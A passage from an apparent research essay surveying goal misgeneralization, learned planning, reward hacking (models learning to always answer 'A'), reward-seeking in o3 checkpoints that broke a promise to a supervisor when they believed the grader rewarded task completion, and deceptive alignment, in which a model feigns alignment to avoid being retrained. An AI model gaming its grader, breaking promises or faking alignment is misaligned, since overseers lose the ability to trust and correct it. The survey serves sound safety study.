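Shah and colleagues use a broader definition, which doesn't require reinforcement learning, an internal search or any representation of a goal inside the network. They count a system as capable of a task if a small amount of tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behavior fits some other goal. This definition is stricter than that of Langosco and colleagues in one respect, because it excludes systems that couldn't have achieved the intended goal.

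In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid collects apples for reward and loses reward when monsters catch it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the agent had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though shields had never earned it reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

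Here the researchers only let the agent run for longer, and its own success produced the distribution shift. Humans similarly changed their own surroundings through farming, cities and medicine. Shah and colleagues found a related effect in an agent that was rewarded for chopping trees while it was still learning. When the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down nearly every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

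Another agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, an expert that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the expert. Shah and colleagues then substituted an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own rewards. It scored much worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost far less reward. This seems to be the clearest illustration of why a competent system with the wrong goal can be worse than one that has lost its competence.

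One experiment used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out a sum. Gopher also did well with one or three unknowns. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. By the paper's definition, Gopher had the goal of asking at least one question. It could just as well be described as copying the format of the examples, and it is hard to see how behavior alone could show which description is right.

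It is unclear whether one case was goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This may have been goal misgeneralization if the tuning mostly used innocent questions, where being informative never conflicted with being harmless. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. If so, the feedback was at fault, and the failure would be one of outer alignment. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such questions had been inconsistent.

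Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice. The sphere-following agent is more informative because other researchers had trained it for a different purpose, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate how often the failure occurs.

### Inside the maze agent

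Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals represented inside one of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). The network had 3.5 million parameters, and during its training the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in the upper right corner of the maze.

They first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it learned to go to the corner" is too simple a description. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close by. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. They concluded that the network pursued several goals and that the situation affected which one it followed.

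About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels (out of 128) that tracked the position of the cheese. To check whether these channels affected behavior, they replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could also steer the network by raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage, at the position where they wanted the network to go. The network often headed there, but moving the real cheese worked better. Other parts of the network that they hadn't found probably also tracked the cheese.

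This is better evidence of an internal goal than the agent's behavior is. But a channel that tracks the cheese's location might be more like a belief than a desire, and Mini and colleagues did not find a procedure that compares possible routes and picks the best. The network may be closer to a collection of rules, such as "go toward nearby cheese" and "otherwise head for the upper right". If so, it would not be a mesa-optimizer as "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines the term, although it misgeneralized in much the way that paper had described.

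### Looking for the situations where a proxy fails

More varied training helped in most of these experiments, but developers have to know which kind of variety matters. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings the way its user prefers. Its developers would have had little reason to include a pandemic in the training data.

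One alternative is to have the system work out which goals fit its training and ask about them. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with a proprietary method. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate goals that corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then picked the correct one. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, which is an improvement on 59.13% but not a complete solution.

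Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to search automatically for levels in which the intended goal and a proxy lead to different results. Their measure is regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret is

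$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the two goals require different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels, and that training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. The first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of those policies will pursue the proxy after deployment and do badly on the true goal. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that ignores the cheese in those levels loses at most 0.01 in average reward, and training may never correct so small a loss. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, since it doesn't model which of those policies training would find.

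Minimax regret training instead tries to make the largest regret as small as possible. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is largest, so a mouse that ignores the cheese keeps getting mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In the theory, the policy can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in every level. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare. This gives the second theorem, which states that after deployment such a policy performs within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on the true goal, whatever mix of these levels it encounters.

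The experiments partly support this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training produced misgeneralization in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of levels separated the goals, and in the dish world until about 1% of levels did. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced version succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero proportion tested, down to 0.001%, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score for each level.

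Without that program, the method has to estimate the best possible score from what the agent has achieved so far. The estimate was too low in the key world, where an agent rarely does well by chance in levels with few chests. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret in the levels that mattered, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The methods also can't work unless the relevant levels appear in training or the adversary can create them.

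In principle, such an adversary gives developers a tool that natural selection lacked. But the guarantee depends on the reward being correct even in the rare situations the adversary finds. That is easy to arrange for cheese in a maze, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in just those situations.

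## What do trained models turn out to pursue?

Training can produce networks that plan ahead, although in the best-studied case nobody has found a separate representation of the objective. Research on language models has focused on which goals they acquire. Some small models learned a crude shortcut that earned full reward in training. In one large training run at OpenAI, the model increasingly tended to do whatever it predicted its grader would reward, which is very different from the human failure to pursue genetic fitness.

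### A network that plans

The game-playing agents of 2022 may have had only rules of thumb. The evidence of learned planning is better in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The character can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game without any built-in simulator or search procedure. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted whether the character would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted which way the character would next push a box off the square. Probes given the network's activity did far better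 than probes given only the board's layout.

Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped an obvious route that turned out to be blocked.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the character's path, the network solved the level by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar size had this effect about 30% of the time. Edits to a box's path worked less often, in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, but still much more often than random ones.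 Jenner and colleagues had already found signs of look-ahead in a chess network in 2024, though Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's team did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design, partly because of the concern about mesa-optimizers. They distinguish having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from searching, which means generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. Their network clearly had plans, since a probe could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network also paced in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more time to improve its plan. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network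 did not search in their sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Some channels in the network's memory each stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means a box there will move that way. Learned weights extend these routes one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so a different route can emerge. If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Erasing the stored values in 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that didn't hold paths.

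This network is much closer to a mesa-optimizer than the cheese-seeking maze agent was, because it builds candidate routes and drops those that fail. Whether it qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. The network tracks where the targets are and builds routes to them, but nobody has found a score that it computes for each route. Its goal may be built into how it extends its plans.

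That goal also matched the reward, since the network was planning to put boxes on targets and earned most of its reward by doing so. The Sokoban research therefore supports the 2019 paper's claim that training in a varied environment can produce something like search (this network trained on 900,000 levels), but it isn't an example of a learned planner with the wrong objective.

### Always answering "A"

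Wrong objectives are easier to find in language models, at least when researchers design the training to encourage them. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned grade-school math problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. In one version of the 1,266 training questions, the correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct for every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. In the other version, the correct answers were in random positions. They trained ten models from three families on each version, then tested them on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

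Many of the smaller models learned to choose answers by position. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, got about 67% of the test questions right after ordinary training and chose A 33% of the time. After training on questions whose correct answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, no better than guessing. The larger Qwen models mostly didn't learn to do this, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone doesn't prevent it.

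The models could still do at least some of the math. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to identify cases in which a model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. In one case, the reasoning explicitly rejected A, but the model chose A. By this measure, the mismatch occurred on 66% of test questions for the biased Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 6% after ordinary training. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19%.

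The training procedure may have encouraged this split. The models first learned to answer with just a letter, then to give the letter before their reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason before answering. By then a model could already have learned to choose A without doing any math.

The habit of choosing A spread to other subjects. On 50 exam questions about biology, logic and other topics, the biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A between 72% and 80% of the time, up from between 24% and 32%. Mishra and colleagues also gave the biased model a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The model was following a rule about position, which has little to do with a liking for harm. Like the insect that mates with red dots, it applied its rule where the rule made no sense. Another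 200 training steps with shuffled answers removed the habit from some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions.

A model that solves two thirds of the problems in training can raise its reward by half if it always chooses A, whereas a model that solves nearly all of them has little to gain. That could explain why the larger Qwen models resisted, although Mishra and colleagues didn't test it.

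Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze this kind of selection mathematically. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$, and suppose that reinforcement learning changes only the weights:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. They prove that if a policy gets less reward in training than the best one, its weight shrinks toward zero. If several policies tie for best, those that started with more weight gain on the others. So even when two objectives get the same reward, training may still favor one, depending on what the model was already likely to do.

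Barzdukas and colleagues then created such a mixture in a small model. It responded to some questions as "Alice", who answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and to others as "Bob", who does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The researchers deliberately built both policies into the model, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like this. The experiment shows how training can select a policy that fails on other inputs, but not which policies an ordinary model contains.

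### Models that follow the grader

Language models can also learn about the grading process itself, which an agent that sees only a maze cannot. Some of their training text describes how developers train and score such models, so they could also learn to pursue a good score from the grader.

This is reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward-hacking, in which a model earns reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A video-game boat that spins in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it has no concept of reward. A model that refrains from cheating on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

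Behavior alone usually can't show what a model is pursuing, because a model that pursues a good score and one that pursues helpfulness will act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the code.

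Let $p$ be the rate at which a model uses some feature of code after learning that the grader prefers it and another authority prefers the alternative. Let $q$ be the rate after the model has learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by the difference in log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The second authority is necessary because a model that is told only about the grader's taste may infer that users share it, as Højmark and colleagues found in early tests with a single authority.

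They tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. They then applied it to four checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less. If the later checkpoints had only been better at absorbing documents, one would expect those choices to have changed by a similar amount.

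The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. Højmark and colleagues measured how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

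In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. So the late checkpoint could be very honest, but this depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. In one transcript the researchers selected as an example, it recalled that the leadership condemned broken promises, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and broke its promise. Written reasoning like this looks more like a search guided by a represented objective than anything in the Sokoban network does. But it is weak evidence on its own, since Højmark and colleagues warn that such reasoning often doesn't closely match what a model does.

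The main reason for caution is that the upward trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the trend with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo may really be less reward-seeking, perhaps because its training was different. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they say a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. For now, the o3 result shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, and it would take more runs to learn how often it does.

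### Why varied training might make this worse

Some researchers have begun to describe reinforcement learning with equations from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

In biology, $z$ is some trait, $w$ is the number of offspring and a bar means an average. A trait becomes more common if organisms with it leave more offspring, even if the trait didn't cause their success. In a simulated example, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with rewarded actions and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait at the start, its frequency couldn't change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a related equation to predict which behaviors would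 grow, based on how common each was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it brought. The model's developers then used the predictions to suppress unwanted habits such as needless formatting.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, however unlikely it was at the start.

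To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 training steps on tasks where a strategy works multiply its weight by about 22,000. If all the tasks are of one kind, the weights of reward-seeking and a rule of thumb for that kind both grow by this factor, so whichever started out more common stays more common. Now divide the 1,000 steps equally among ten kinds of task. Each specialized rule works in only 100 steps, which multiply its weight by 2.7, while reward-seeking works in all 1,000 and its weight still grows by a factor of 22,000. Reward-seeking can then overtake the specialized rules even if it started out 8,000 times rarer.

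This resembles the 2019 argument that varied environments favor search, because a system needs to learn search only once to use it everywhere. It also complicates the lesson of the CoinRun experiments, where variety fixed the problem. Variety exposes a proxy that works only in some levels, but a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score well in every environment.

However, the argument also applies to a sincere wish to do what the user asks. That wish is useful in every kind of task too, so variety should favor it over narrow rules. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it mainly where graders reward something other than what users want, for example when a model can pass a test by editing the test file. Højmark and colleagues found that a model that another group had trained to do this was much more sensitive to the grader's preferences. On one coding choice, the average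 shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Accurate graders therefore seem to matter at least as much as varied tasks.

### The reverse of the human case

People mostly ignore the criterion that selected them, whereas a reward-seeking model follows its criterion closely. This comparison is an interpretation that the o3 experiment did not test, but it suggests that the two failures belong in different categories. If the base objective is the grader's score and the model pursues a high score, inner alignment has more or less succeeded. The remaining gap between what the grader rewards and what the developers want is a problem of outer alignment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses the term "fitness-seeking" for a wider family of such motives. According to its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misbehavior of current systems increasingly resembles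 fitness-seeking.

One plausible reason for the difference is that early humans lacked the information to learn about their genetic fitness, while language models can read about graders.

The classification is less clear without a grader. A model that pursued a high score has no definite goal in a situation that nobody scores, and its behavior there could be a new failure of generalization. Højmark and colleagues treat the reward process as another proxy, like the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. They compare it with what the developers intended, and by that standard the model has learned the wrong goal.

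A model might also seek reward only as a means to something else. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer has its own objective but understands the base objective, and it acts on the base objective during training so that training won't change its own. This requires the system to have an objective that covers what happens after its next parameter update, to know that training is selecting it by some criterion, and to expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Such a system would score as well as an aligned one, but its mesa-objective could be almost anything.

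The 2019 paper uses humans to show how a system might learn what its base objective is without adopting it. People learned about evolution by studying the world, rather than inheriting that knowledge in their genes. Knowing about it gave them no reason to pretend to care about fitness, because natural selection can't change the desires of someone who fails to have children. Gradient descent can change a model's goals directly, so a model that understood this would have a motive for deception that humans never had.

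The o3 experiment can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues reward to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both, because either kind of model changes its behavior when its beliefs about the grader change. The two would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect the other goal, but that condition is hard to create in a test.
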